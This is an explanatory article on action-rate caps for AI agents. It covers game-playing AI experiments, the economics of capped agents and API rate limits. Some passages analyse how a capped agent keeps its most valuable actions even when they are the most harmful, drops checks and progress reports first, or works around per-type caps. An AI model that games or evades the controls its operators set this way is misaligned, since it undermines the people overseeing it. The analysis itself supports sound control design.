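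Human players had much higher peaks than AlphaStar, but the highest human figures are a poor measure of skill because nobody deliberately makes 4,166 separate decisions a minute. Korzekwa notes that a player who changes the computer's keyboard settings can hold down a key and produce over 100 commands a second, or 6,000 a minute. The 99.9th percentiles are a fairer comparison, and AlphaStar's are still 27 to 48 per cent lower.

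On average, however, AlphaStar took 3 to 13 per cent more effective actions than its opponents, with fewer actions in total. Vinyals and colleagues report average actions per minute (APM) of 200, 205 and 259 for the program as Terran, Protoss and Zerg, compared with 260, 234 and 317 for humans. Between 81 and 92 per cent of AlphaStar's actions were effective, compared with 65 to 71 per cent of the humans'. If a rule held both sides to the same APM, the program would therefore take more effective actions.

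Neither measure reflects how much an action matters. Korzekwa played a match against the game's built-in opponent with as much pointless clicking as he could and averaged 130 APM. He had averaged 50 in a normal match the same day and did about equally well. EPM would remove much of that clicking, but it depends on a rule about which commands are redundant. *Actions per Minute*, an article on Liquipedia, a wiki for competitive players, discusses similar tools for the original StarCraft and calls such a rule a "strong assumption" because it supposes there is one effective way to play. EPM also gives an order to build a worker the same weight as a retreat that saves an army.

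### Training under looser and tighter caps

DeepMind's experiment with different caps gives the best evidence of how much strength the limit cost. The team trained a version of AlphaStar under each setting and rated it by Elo, a system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Each rating came from 11,000 games against a fixed group of test opponents. Vinyals and colleagues calculate the probability that player A beats player B from their ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$:

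$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)/400}}.$$

They also give an approximation based on the normal distribution, $\Phi((r_A - r_B)/400)$, which produces somewhat higher win rates for the stronger player. The last two columns of the table show each formula's result for a match between the version with the normal cap and the version in that row.

| Share of normal cap | Nominal actions a minute | Elo | Wins for normal-cap version, main formula | Wins for normal-cap version, approximation |
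|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 98% | over 99% |
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 | 73% | 84% |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 | 58% | 62% |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 | – | – |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 | 58% | 63% |
| No cap | no limit | 1,392 | 59% | 64% |

The first row shows zero because DeepMind set the scale so that a bot that never acts has a rating of zero. The formula's 98 per cent is too low for a match against an opponent that can't move, so the win rates are only rough when the rating gap is large.

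Halving the cap made no measurable difference. A gap of four points changes the expected win rate by a quarter of a percentage point, which is less than the random error in 11,000 games. Even when limited to about 26 actions a minute, a tenth of its normal allowance, the program scored far above the built-in elite bot's 603. The main formula predicts that it would beat the bot in about 80 per cent of games.

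The first 26 actions a minute added 1,145 points to AlphaStar's performance, the next 40 added 274, the next 66 added 117, and the 132 after that added four. The shadow price of an action, meaning how much a capped agent gains from being allowed one more, fell almost to zero well before the normal cap. Halving AlphaStar's actions would therefore have barely weakened it.

The ratings don't show how the program adapted. It may have dropped its least useful commands or learned strategies that need fewer commands. At half the normal cap, it may have needed to cut only a few actions.

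The decline above 100 per cent is harder to explain, because a program allowed to act faster doesn't have to. Vinyals and colleagues say this is possibly because the faster versions spent more of their training perfecting micro and less learning diverse strategies. This fits TLO's impression that play became more varied under the tighter cap. But the experiment measured strength and didn't compare the variety of strategies under each cap, so the explanation remains a guess.

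The experiment's set-up allows at least two other explanations. Each version trained for a fixed 10 billion steps. If a step is one decision by the program, a version that acts more often uses more steps per game and so gets through fewer games. The versions also trained largely against themselves and their own earlier copies, so a version with no cap would have learned to deal with extremely fast opponents. But many of the test opponents came from AlphaStar's main training and had developed under the normal cap.

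More training might therefore have removed or reversed the decline. The experiment also covered only one map and Protoss against Protoss, and it left out the specialised opponents that DeepMind used in full training to expose the program's weaknesses. Adding those opponents under the normal cap raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a larger gain than any change of cap between 25 per cent and no limit produced. The published results give one rating per cap and do not show how much it would vary if the team repeated the training.

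Each of these versions had also learned to play under its own cap. If an operator instead caps an agent after training, the agent may depend on actions that the cap blocks. In DeepMind's nearest test of this, the version that had only imitated humans played against itself under various limits. Vinyals and colleagues report that the normal cap didn't affect its performance, but that version had learned from people, who already play within human limits. A sudden limit of 22 actions in five seconds might have hurt the December program much more, because it had learned to win battles in bursts of nearly 500 APM.

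## Dota 2, racing and chess: games where speed mattered less

AlphaStar lost almost no strength when DeepMind halved its cap, even though StarCraft rewards speed more than most games do. Programs for other games have also played top human players under limits on action rate or reaction time. Like AlphaStar's cap and delays, these are separate constraints.

The two overlap slightly, because a program that acts rarely may have to wait for its next turn before it can respond to an event. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, a study of the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, give a formula for this. If a program acts every $f$ frames of the game and each decision takes effect $d$ decisions later, then on average

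$$\text{reaction time} = df + \frac{f-1}{2} \text{ frames}.$$

One of their programs had $f = 2$ and $d = 7$, which gives a reaction time of 14.5 frames. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so this is about 242 milliseconds, close to the average person's 250. But the program took 1,800 actions a minute, while top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400.

### One hero instead of an army

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI's program for the game, OpenAI Five, used a copy of the same neural network for each of its five heroes.

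Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, which allowed each hero at most 450 actions a minute. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) explains that this made the game faster to run and brought the program's reactions closer to a human's. The fixed interval also prevented bursts like AlphaStar's, since a hero could take at most 38 actions in five seconds. When OpenAI announced the program in June 2018, it was averaging 150 to 170 actions a minute, little more than a third of the maximum (OpenAI, 2018).

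The network could also choose which of the four frames an action took effect on. It never learned to use this option, and the team got better results by always acting on the first frame.

Berner and colleagues call reaction time the key measure of dexterity in Dota, whereas in StarCraft it is actions per minute, because so many units need orders. A Dota hero may take several seconds to walk somewhere, and repeating the order doesn't get it there sooner. Many of its abilities also need time to recharge. If each unit could make good use of 60 orders a minute, an army of 40 units could use 2,400. AlphaStar's cap of 264 actions a minute would then be more than a single hero needed, but only about a ninth of what the army could use.

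OpenAI left out the items that let a Dota player control several units at once because supporting them would have added technical complexity. Its results therefore don't cover the part of the game where extra actions would probably have helped most.

In July 2018, OpenAI raised the program's average reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and reported no evidence that its play changed. It thought this was because the program's strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. The observation was informal and OpenAI gave no figures. It had also recently added heroes and lifted several restrictions, so a small loss of strength could easily have gone unnoticed. In June, OpenAI had said that differences in speed matter most in one-on-one games. Its earlier one-on-one program reacted in 67 milliseconds.

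The final program reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, with a range of 167 to 267. It received four frames at a time, and the game ran for another four while the network chose an action. It therefore responded to an event five to eight frames later, depending on where the event fell in the group of four.

The 2019 paper reports no experiment like AlphaStar's with different caps. Berner and colleagues varied other settings, including the amount of training data per update, the age of that data and how far ahead the program valued rewards, but every run whose settings they list acted on every fourth frame. So their results can't show how well OpenAI Five would have played with a tenth of its actions, or with four times as many.

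The match record gives some indirect evidence that speed mattered less in Dota 2. In August 2018, with its slower reactions, OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, Dota's annual championship. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It still acted on every fourth frame and reacted about as slowly as before, so speed can't explain the improvement. Between the two events, OpenAI had trained it for months longer and doubled the size of the network's memory layer. The program then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, although the human side abandoned the game in more than two-fifths of those wins.

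### Ten actions a second on a racetrack

Sony's AI laboratory tested both constraints on Gran Turismo Sophy, its program for the PlayStation racing simulator Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that acts ten times a second. Each action sets the steering and either the throttle or the brake, and the game holds those settings until the next action. At 300 kilometres an hour, the car travels more than eight metres between actions.

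Competitive human drivers use wheels and pedals that send signals 60 times a second. Drivers don't make 60 separate decisions a second, but they can turn a wheel smoothly, whereas Sophy steers in steps. Sophy's developers tried frequencies from 5 to 60 actions a second and found no substantial gain above 10. A car's momentum may be the reason, since it limits how much a driver can change in a tenth of a second. The developers didn't publish lap times for each frequency, so it is unclear how low the rate could go before Sophy slowed down.

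Sophy normally reacted in 23 to 30 milliseconds. To test slower reactions, the team retrained it with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds and had it drive alone on the Lago Maggiore track. Wurman and colleagues report that all three versions achieved a superhuman lap time, but don't give the times.

Even without added delay, Sophy's margin over humans on that track was small. In a July 2021 trial, its time was 114.249 seconds, less than 0.2 per cent faster than the 114.466 set by Valerio Gallo, one of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers. After seeing Sophy's route around the track, Gallo improved to 114.181, faster than Sophy's trial time. Without the delayed versions' lap times, one can't tell how much the delay slowed them or whether they would have beaten Gallo's later lap.

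A solo lap is also an easy test for a program with slow reactions. The track doesn't move, and Sophy had a map of roughly the next six seconds of it, so information a quarter of a second old was nearly as useful as current information. The delay test didn't include other drivers, who are harder to predict.

Sophy raced against people without the added delay. In July 2021 a team of four Sophy cars lost to four leading Japanese drivers by 86 points to 70. The engineers then enlarged the network, improved the training and gave Sophy better practice opponents, and in October Sophy won the rematch 104 to 52. Like OpenAI Five, Sophy went from losing to winning without acting more often.

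### What delay costs in a fighting game

In a fighting game, the opponent can change the situation within a few frames, so slow reactions hurt a player much more. *At Human Speed* followed an earlier project, *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The main criticism of the earlier programs was that they reacted in 33 milliseconds, while people take more than 200. Those programs remained fairly strong with a delay of two or four frames, but their performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames, or 100 to 170 milliseconds.

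Firoiu and colleagues studied slow reactions by queuing each decision so that it took effect a fixed number of steps later. Within each comparison, the program acted equally often whatever the delay, which separates the effect of slow reactions from that of fewer actions. Delays of up to 250 milliseconds sharply lowered performance against the game's built-in opponent. In tests on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds, scores fell significantly in five, and the results for Ms. Pac-Man were mixed.

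A delayed program must choose an action for a situation it can't yet see. Its character may be jumping or stunned by the time the action takes effect. Smash Bros. has more than 300 such states, each of which can change the best move. Firoiu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the coming situation from the current one and the actions already in the queue. When they trained several versions against one another, the one that predicted across the whole delay clearly beat those that predicted half of it or none.

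They also tested the programs against Professor Pro, the UK's top player, ranked 41st in the world. With a delay of six steps, or about 208 milliseconds by the formula above, the predicting version won three games out of eight and the version without prediction lost all six of its games. With seven steps, the predicting version won two out of seven. Three wins spread at random over the 14 games at six steps would all go to the predicting version about 15 per cent of the time. With so few games, the contests between programs are better evidence that prediction helps.

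Prediction therefore recovered part of the performance lost to the delay, though the program still lost more games than it won. Prediction also took computing time, and with a delay of nine steps the program could no longer predict fast enough to play in real time. A delay is likely to hurt an agent less as its predictions become more accurate and need less computation, but prediction cannot give an agent more actions than a rate cap allows.

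*For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) studies action frequency in Street Fighter II, using programs that choose how many frames to skip with each action. Deciding on every frame gives a program faster reactions than any human, but long gaps between decisions can leave it unresponsive at crucial moments. The game's built-in opponents were vulnerable to a player who repeats one action, a trick that programs learn more easily when they decide less often. Acting less often can therefore look harmless or even helpful against a weak opponent. Firoiu and colleagues met a similar problem, since their predicting programs did slightly worse than the others against their game's built-in opponent.

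They also suggest that a program able to choose not to act might learn better, because having fewer actions makes it easier to work out which ones led to success. This could be another reason AlphaStar did worse in training without a cap, though nobody has tested it.

### Equal numbers of moves

The rules of chess and Go are stricter than any of these limits, because the players take turns and so make the same number of moves. Even so, the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Programs now beat the best people at both games.

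An agent limited to a human's action rate can still outperform humans, especially in games where a few actions decide the outcome. A chess program can win by choosing better moves, partly because it evaluates far more possibilities before each one. Each move also matters more than in a real-time game. Berner and colleagues put a typical game of chess at 80 moves and one of Go at 150, compared with about 20,000 steps for OpenAI Five in a game of Dota. OpenAI pointed out that nearly every move in chess and Go is strategic, while most actions in Dota have little effect on their own.

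The human player in these games also sees every move and often has minutes to think about it, but still loses. Someone supervising an AI agent can switch it off and doesn't have to outplay it, but must still recognise a harmful action.

The chess argument covers only games in which both sides act equally often, so it doesn't show that rate caps have no effect on strong programs. If a beginner playing White could make two moves for each one by the world's strongest chess program, and the aim were to capture the king, the beginner could win in two turns. On the first turn, White could move a knight from b1 to c3 and then to b5. No single reply could save the program's king, which is still boxed in by its own pieces. On the second turn, the knight would move to c7 and then take the king on e8.

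Even an agent that always chooses perfectly can therefore lose if its cap is too low for the pace of events. A chess position also stays the same while a player thinks, but a market or a computer network keeps changing while a capped agent waits for its next action. How much a cap weakens an agent depends on how many useful actions the situation allows in that time, and a typical human's action rate is only a rough guide to that number. Sophy gained no substantial advantage from more than 600 actions a minute, but a player commanding 40 units in a StarCraft battle could use far more.

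## How a capped agent chooses which actions to give up

A cap forces an agent to leave some opportunities unused, and what it loses depends on which ones it leaves. Suppose it meets $n$ opportunities while the cap applies and may take at most $K$ of them. Let $v_i$ be the gain from taking opportunity $i$ instead of leaving it alone, measured by whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the agent takes the opportunity and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's problem is

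$$\max \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le K.$$

If the gains add up, the agent does best by taking the $K$ opportunities with the largest gains, skipping any that wouldn't help it. Any other choice takes a smaller gain and leaves a larger one, so swapping the two would improve it.

### The shadow price

An agent rarely has the whole list in front of it. It can reach the same result by charging itself a price $\lambda$ for each action and looking at one opportunity at a time. Its total, after paying for any actions above the cap and collecting for any below it, is

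$$\sum_i v_i x_i - \lambda\Big(\sum_i x_i - K\Big) = \sum_i (v_i - \lambda)\,x_i + \lambda K.$$

The last term is fixed, so the agent does best by acting when $v_i$ is greater than $\lambda$ and declining when it is smaller. At $\lambda = 0$, it takes every opportunity with a positive gain. If there are more than $K$ of these, $\lambda$ has to rise until exactly $K$ remain, with the agent breaking any ties as it likes. This choice also solves the original problem, because the $\lambda$ terms cancel when the agent takes exactly $K$ actions, and a better choice within the cap would have given a higher total at the same $\lambda$.

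This $\lambda$ is the shadow price. An agent may decline an action worth 8 because it expects to gain 10 by using the same allowance elsewhere. If the agent wouldn't have used its whole allowance anyway, the shadow price is zero and the cap changes nothing.

### A worked example

Take 100 opportunities, of which 5 are worth 100 each, 15 are worth 10 and 80 are worth 1. Together they are worth 730.

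| Actions allowed | Value kept by the best choice | Share of 730 | Gain from one more action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 68% | 10 |
| 10 | 550 | 75% | 10 |
| 20 | 650 | 89% | 1 |
| 50 | 680 | 93% | 1 |
| 100 | 730 | 100% | 0 |

Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities with a total value of 730 and can act on only 20 of them. If it picks the 20 most valuable, it gives up 80 per cent of its actions but loses only 11 per cent of the value. If it picks 20 at random, it keeps 146 on average, or 20 per cent. If all 100 opportunities were equally valuable, any 20 would keep 20 per cent.

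The average action is also worth more under a cap of 20, at 32.5 compared with 7.3 without the cap. A supervisor would see a fifth as many actions, with more than four times the effect on the agent's goal per action on average.

### Budgets over time

Most agents meet their opportunities one after another, and each action changes what comes next. A Markov decision process describes this by the possible situations, the actions available in each, their rewards and the probabilities of moving to each new situation. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a limit on it. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) studies how to maximise the average reward over time while keeping the average cost below a limit. If acting costs 1 and waiting costs 0, this limit is a cap on the average action rate. The threshold rule still applies, but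 $v_i$ must now include how acting affects everything that follows.

With ten actions allowed in the worked example, the cutoff value is 10, and the agent can take only five of the 15 opportunities tied at that value. It could accept each with a probability of one third, or take every third one. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* proves that an agent with one limit on an average, such as its action rate, never needs to randomise in more than one situation, and that alternating between choices works as well.

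An agent can learn by trial and error how large a penalty to place on each action that counts toward its limit. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that raises the penalty whenever the agent exceeds its limit, which makes staying within the limit more important in the next round of training.

However, a limit on the average still allows large bursts, so it can't replace the hard caps that rate limiters enforce. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) combines the two approaches in mobile networks where transmitters have energy budgets and phones may switch transmitter only so many times. During training, the system learns penalties for using its budgets and is allowed to exceed those budgets so that it can learn from its violations. Once the system is running, software blocks any action that would exceed the remaining budget.

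Under a hard limit, the price also changes as the allowance runs down. Let $W_n(k)$ be the most the agent can expect to gain from the next $n$ opportunities with $k$ actions left. If each opportunity expires at once, the agent should take the present one when

$$v > W_n(k) - W_n(k-1).$$

The right-hand side is what the agent would lose later by having one action fewer. Suppose it has one action left, and each new opportunity has a 5 per cent chance of being worth 100, a 15 per cent chance of being worth 10 and an 80 per cent chance of being worth 1. If only one more is to come, saving the action is worth 7.3 on average, so the agent should accept a 10. If two more are to come, saving it is worth

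$$0.05 \times 100 + 0.15 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 7.3 = 12.34,$$

so it should decline the 10 and hold out for a 100.

A full token bucket gives an agent a reason to act rather than save its actions. New tokens are discarded while the bucket is full, so the agent gains little by saving one and may as well spend it on something trivial. An agent that rarely acts can therefore become more active once its bucket is full, without any change in its goals.

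### When the agent doesn't know the values

So far the agent has known what each opportunity is worth, or at least the odds. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) drops that assumption. In the standard bandit problem, a gambler must find out which of several slot machines ("bandits") pays best by playing them. In the paper's version, each play also uses up limited resources, such as money or stock, and the game ends when any of them runs out. The gambler may also sit out a round, which uses only time.

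Their analysis gives each resource a price, and one of their two algorithms estimates the prices as it goes, choosing whichever option looks most cost-effective. The difficulty is that every experiment uses up budget that the agent could have spent on an option it already knew to be good. With $m$ options, a smallest budget of $B$ and a best possible expected total of $\text{OPT}$, the algorithm's shortfall is at most of the order of

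$$\sqrt{m\,\text{OPT}} + \text{OPT}\sqrt{m/B},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Divided by $\text{OPT}$, this becomes $\sqrt{m/\text{OPT}} + \sqrt{m/B}$. If the budget and the best possible total both fall to a quarter, the guaranteed limit on the proportion lost to ignorance doubles. Badanidiyuru and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. A tight cap therefore hurts an agent in unfamiliar surroundings twice, by allowing fewer useful actions and by leaving fewer with which to find out what is useful.

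Even this result assumes that each option's rewards come from a fixed probability distribution. *Adversarial bandits with knapsacks* removes that assumption and compares the agent with the best fixed mixture of options. The best possible guarantee is a fraction of that mixture's reward, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Badanidiyuru and colleagues also give an example relevant to setting a separate cap for each type of action. Suppose a company lets an agent send ten emails, make ten payments and edit ten files a day, and each action is worth 1 to the agent. The agent gains 10 a day if it only sends emails, but 30 if it rotates between all three. Because an agent that reaches one limit can switch to another type of action, $N(T)$ has to include every type.

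### When a cap costs little and when it costs a lot

A cap weakens an agent little when a few opportunities account for most of the value, the agent can recognise them, and they remain available until it has an action to spare. AlphaStar may have come close to meeting these conditions, since it lost almost no strength at half its normal cap. An agent that sorts a day's incoming mail and replies to the five most important messages meets them, provided it can identify those five.

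A capped agent loses more when opportunities expire, especially if they come in clusters. Suppose the 20 most valuable opportunities in the worked example all arrive in the same minute and vanish at the end of it. With a quota of 20, the agent could take them all, for a total of 650. With a cap of six a minute, it could take only the five worth 100 and one worth 10, for a total of 510. If the opportunities didn't expire, the six-a-minute cap would only delay the agent by about three minutes.

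Tasks that need steady control are different because the value of each action depends on the others. An agent balancing a pole can't make the five most valuable corrections and skip the rest, since each one it skips makes another necessary. Likewise, completing only 20 steps of a 30-step task may be worth nothing. A total quota of 20 steps makes the task impossible to finish, while a rate cap only delays it, unless the task has a deadline.

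### Programs that learned when to act

Experiments outside strategy games show how far a program can cut its actions by choosing them well. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) studied how to disturb neural networks playing five Atari games by slightly altering the images they received. Earlier attacks had interfered at every step, but Lin and colleagues interfered only when the network strongly preferred its best action to its worst. In Pong, for example, a disturbance matters when the ball is about to reach the paddle but not when it is far away.

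On average, interfering in 25 per cent of the steps lowered the scores as much as interfering in all of them, so the other three-quarters of the interventions added almost nothing. But the team tried different thresholds in each game to find the lowest rate that matched constant interference, and 25 per cent is the average of those rates. An attacker with a fixed allowance and no chance to experiment would probably do somewhat worse.

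Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, trained programs to decide when to act. At each step, the program could either choose an action and incur a fixed penalty, or leave the choice to a default policy. Jacq and colleagues prove that the program should take control only when the value of its best action exceeds the average value of the default policy's actions by more than the penalty. This is the threshold rule, with the penalty as the shadow price.

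The trained programs mostly took control where one would expect. In Breakout they did so moments before the ball reached the paddle, and in Bowling while they were aiming, after which nothing they did could affect the throw. Jacq and colleagues then compared scores with those of a standard program that controlled every step. With a default that moved at random, the selective program scored:

- almost 100 per cent as much in Gravitar, controlling fewer than 10 per cent of the steps
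- 80 per cent as much in Zaxxon, controlling fewer than 30 per cent
- more than 100 per cent as much in PrivateEye, controlling 20 per cent.

Each figure is an average of only three training runs. The default policy also pressed buttons at random whenever the program did not choose an action, so the game still received an action at every step. The experiment shows that few of the *choices* mattered. A capped agent would have to do nothing between its allowed actions, which could work better or worse than pressing buttons at random.

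Too high a penalty can stop an agent from acting at all. In a small maze with a treasure, Jacq and colleagues found that the program never took control when the penalty was 0.05. A cap doesn't penalize the actions it allows, so a capped agent will still act on a poor opportunity if it expects no better one.

The studies also measure the importance of a moment differently. Lin and colleagues compared the network's best action with its worst, which suited their aim of making it take the worst. When Jacq and colleagues tried a similar measure in their maze, it mainly picked out places near the treasure and missed important steps such as collecting the key. A capped agent needs to compare acting with waiting. If doing nothing is perfectly safe, the risk of one disastrous action doesn't justify using any of its allowance.

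Programs can also make fewer decisions by making each one last longer. In *Towards TempoRL*, Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues trained a program on small grid worlds to choose both an action and how long to repeat it. If a cap counts decisions, repeating an action for 50 steps counts as one decision, the same as taking it for one step.

### More time to think about each action

A capped agent that is still free to reason can use the time between actions to compare more options, predict their consequences or check its facts.

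Suppose an action is worth 10 on average after one second of thought and 14 after ten seconds. Without a cap, an agent that thinks about one thing at a time does better by acting quickly, because 60 quick actions a minute are worth 600 in total, while six slower ones are worth 84. Under a cap of six actions a minute, it does better by thinking for the full ten seconds, which gives it a total of 84 rather than 60. Its total is still 86 per cent lower than without the cap, but each action is worth 40 per cent more.

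Researchers treat the choice of what to think about as a separate decision problem. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) calls such problems metalevel Markov decision processes, in which the "actions" are computations. More thinking is worthwhile as long as the expected improvement in the action outweighs the drawbacks of thinking longer. A rate cap reduces those drawbacks because time spent thinking no longer displaces another action.

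Thinking longer improves an action only if the options differ enough for the choice to matter and the agent can tell them apart by reasoning. If it lacks a fact that only an experiment could supply, more reasoning won't help, and the cap may prevent the experiment. The situation must also stay the same while the agent thinks, and the cap must not restrict the thinking too, as a limit on requests to the model does.

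The Atari experiments don't test this effect, since neither team gave its programs more time to compute before each action. Jacq and colleagues found that light penalties doubled the score in Frostbite, but they attributed this to better exploration. Their maze had a small reward near the start. The ordinary program mostly took that reward, whereas a program with a penalty of 0.03 kept moving at random and eventually found the treasure, so it learned more during training without any extra time to compute each action.

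Extra time to think helps an agent pursue whatever goal it has, so an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may use that time to carry out the wrong plan more effectively.

### The agent's ranking and people's

A capped agent keeps the actions it values most. People who impose a cap for safety care about harm, and ranking the actions by harm may give a very different order. The table shows what happens when the agent keeps the 20 it values most of the earlier 100 opportunities, with 100 units of total harm spread across all 100 in different ways.

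| Where the harm lies | Total harm under the cap | Average harm per action, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the agent's gain | 89 | 1 → 4.5 |
| Unrelated to the agent's gain | 20 on average | 1 → 1 |
| Only in the 80 least valuable actions | 0 | 1 → 0 |

The last row might describe an assistant that sends many pointless messages and drops them first when its cap is lowered. The first row might describe a fraudster's agent, whose largest thefts are the most valuable and the most harmful. A cap of 20 removes four-fifths of the fraud agent's actions but only 11 per cent of the damage.

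The harm inequality still holds in the first row, but the capped agent comes closer to the maximum than the uncapped one does. The most harmful action does about 13.7 units of harm, so 20 actions could do at most 274, and the capped agent does about a third of that. Without the cap, the agent's 100 actions do only 7 per cent of their maximum. An operator who estimates $h$ from an uncapped agent's average action will therefore underestimate how much harm a capped one can do.

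An attacker's ranking of its targets is predictable. *A mechanism design overview of Sedna* (2026) analyses a cartel that profits from attacking other people's transactions. If the cartel can make only a fixed number of attacks, it picks those with the largest gain. If some attacks use more of its limited capacity than others, the gain per unit of capacity matters instead, and the cartel may prefer many small attacks to a few large ones. Even a moderate cut in the profit from one target can then make the cartel drop it, though the cartel can use the freed capacity to attack another.

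An operator can use the same arithmetic to bring the agent's ranking closer to people's, by making actions that could do more harm use more of the allowance. Suppose the agent has 20 tokens, and each of the five actions worth 100 now requires 20 tokens while the others still require one. A single large action would use the whole allowance and gain the agent 100, so it does better to take the 15 actions worth 10 and five of those worth 1, for a total of 155. It gives up all five of its most valuable actions, which it would have kept under a plain cap. This protects people only if the operator has set the higher requirements on the right actions. If those actions were harmless, the agent loses most of its value needlessly.

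Reallocation can also change how harmful an action is. An agent rewarded for completing tasks may gain little from checking a recipient's address, making a backup or reporting its progress. If these count towards the cap, they are likely to be among the first actions it drops, which makes the remaining payments and deletions riskier. An operator can avoid this by leaving checks and reports out of the count or by reserving an allowance for them.

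## Rate limits and spending caps on model APIs and agent tools

How a cap limits an agent depends on what the cap counts. Companies that sell access to language models limit requests, text and spending. They measure text in tokens, which are fragments of roughly a word each and are unrelated to the tokens in a token bucket. An agent typically sends the full record of its task with every request, so on a long task it often reaches the text limit well before the request limit.

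### The providers' limits in late 2026

The table shows what three providers allow on their paid tiers. The figures for OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 date from November 2026, and those for Google's Gemini models date from July. Google sets request and token limits for each model and shows customers their own limits in their accounts.

| Provider and tier | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute | Spending a month |
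|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Build | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| OpenAI, Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 |
| OpenAI, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |
| Anthropic, Start | 4,000 | 2 million in, 400,000 out | $500 |
| Anthropic, Build | 10,000 | 5 million in, 1 million out | $1,000 |
| Anthropic, Scale | 13,000 | 10 million in, 2 million out | $200,000 |
| Google, Tier 1 | varies | varies | $250 |
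| Google, Tier 2 | varies | varies | $2,000 |
| Google, Tier 3 | varies | varies | $20,000 to over $100,000 |

The token figures aren't directly comparable, because the providers count differently. OpenAI counts each request as its estimated length or the longest answer the customer has allowed, whichever is larger, so a program that allows very long answers uses up its allowance even when the answers are short. Anthropic counts the tokens the model actually writes and leaves out most cached input, which is text it has recently processed and stored. Without caching, an agent that sends a 50,000-token record with each request can make 40 requests a minute on Anthropic's lowest standard tier. If Anthropic has cached 48,000 of those tokens, only 2,000 count, and the input limit allows 1,000 requests a minute.

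OpenAI applies its limits to an organisation and to each project within it. It also limits how quickly traffic may grow. As a rule of thumb, a customer already sending a million input tokens a minute should increase that by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 40 million would take about two and a quarter hours. A customer who increases traffic too suddenly can receive an error while still well below the ordinary limits.

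Google limits each project's requests per minute and per day, and the daily count resets at midnight Pacific time. Its monthly spending cap covers all projects on a billing account combined. Google also limits spending over any ten minutes to $10 on Tier 1 and $200 on Tiers 2 and 3, although whether this limit applies depends on the customer's billing history. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026) reports that these limits were added to Google's documentation on 23 June 2026. A Tier 1 customer spending at the ten-minute limit would reach the monthly cap in a little over four hours, and a Tier 2 customer in 100 minutes. Without the ten-minute limit, a faulty agent could spend the same amount in seconds if the other limits allowed it.

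All three providers answer a request above a rate limit with error 429, and the program can try again after a pause. Anthropic uses the same number and error type when a customer reaches the monthly cap for its tier, but retrying then fails until the next month or until Anthropic grants a higher limit. That response omits the usual waiting time and carries a separate code, but an agent programmed to retry after every 429 may ignore both and keep trying for days. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists separate codes for the company's own monthly limit, the limits a customer sets and an empty prepaid balance, and retrying doesn't help with any of them.

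The monthly caps can be far higher than a customer's past spending. An OpenAI customer reaches the Grow tier after buying $500 of credits in total, and the tier's monthly limit is 400 times that amount. A prepaid balance or a self-imposed limit protects a small company on this tier much more than the monthly cap does.

### Calling the model and acting on the world

These limits apply to the agent's use of the model, which is only loosely related to what it does elsewhere. If a command to another program takes 50 tokens to write, a limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute allows 8,000 commands a minute, twice the number of requests Anthropic allows on the same tier. A single command may also start a script that does far more.

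The number of API calls can understate the number of model requests. Anthropic lets customers submit up to 100,000 requests in one batch for later processing. On the lowest standard tier, a customer may have 200,000 requests waiting at once, so two calls can fill the queue.

A service that an agent contacts may have its own cap, which applies whichever model the agent uses. GitHub, for example, allows 80 content-generating requests a minute. An agent that runs a downloaded model on its owner's computers sends nothing to a model provider, so none of the limits in the table apply to it. Its speed depends on the hardware and on the limits of the services it contacts.

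A company that wants to limit what its agent does therefore has to put a cap between the agent and its tools, in the software that runs the agent.

### One run through GitHub's controls

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents on programming projects. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that "we assume an agent will try to read and write state that it shouldn't", so the system limits the agent's changes to a project separately from its use of the model.

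Suppose a project has an agent that runs whenever a user files a bug report. The agent reads the report, labels it and posts a comment.

Before the agent starts, a short job checks whether it should run. The job typically takes 10 to 30 seconds and costs little because it doesn't call a model. It can cancel the run if, for example, the report already has a "duplicate" label or the user has triggered too many runs in the past hour. It can also enforce a daily token limit across all runs of the workflow that the same user triggered in the past 24 hours. As of June 2026, GitHub's *Cost Management* gives example limits of 15 million tokens a day and 5 million for a single run, counted in "effective" tokens, a normalised measure of use. GitHub's later documentation describes a daily limit in AI Credits, worth one cent each.

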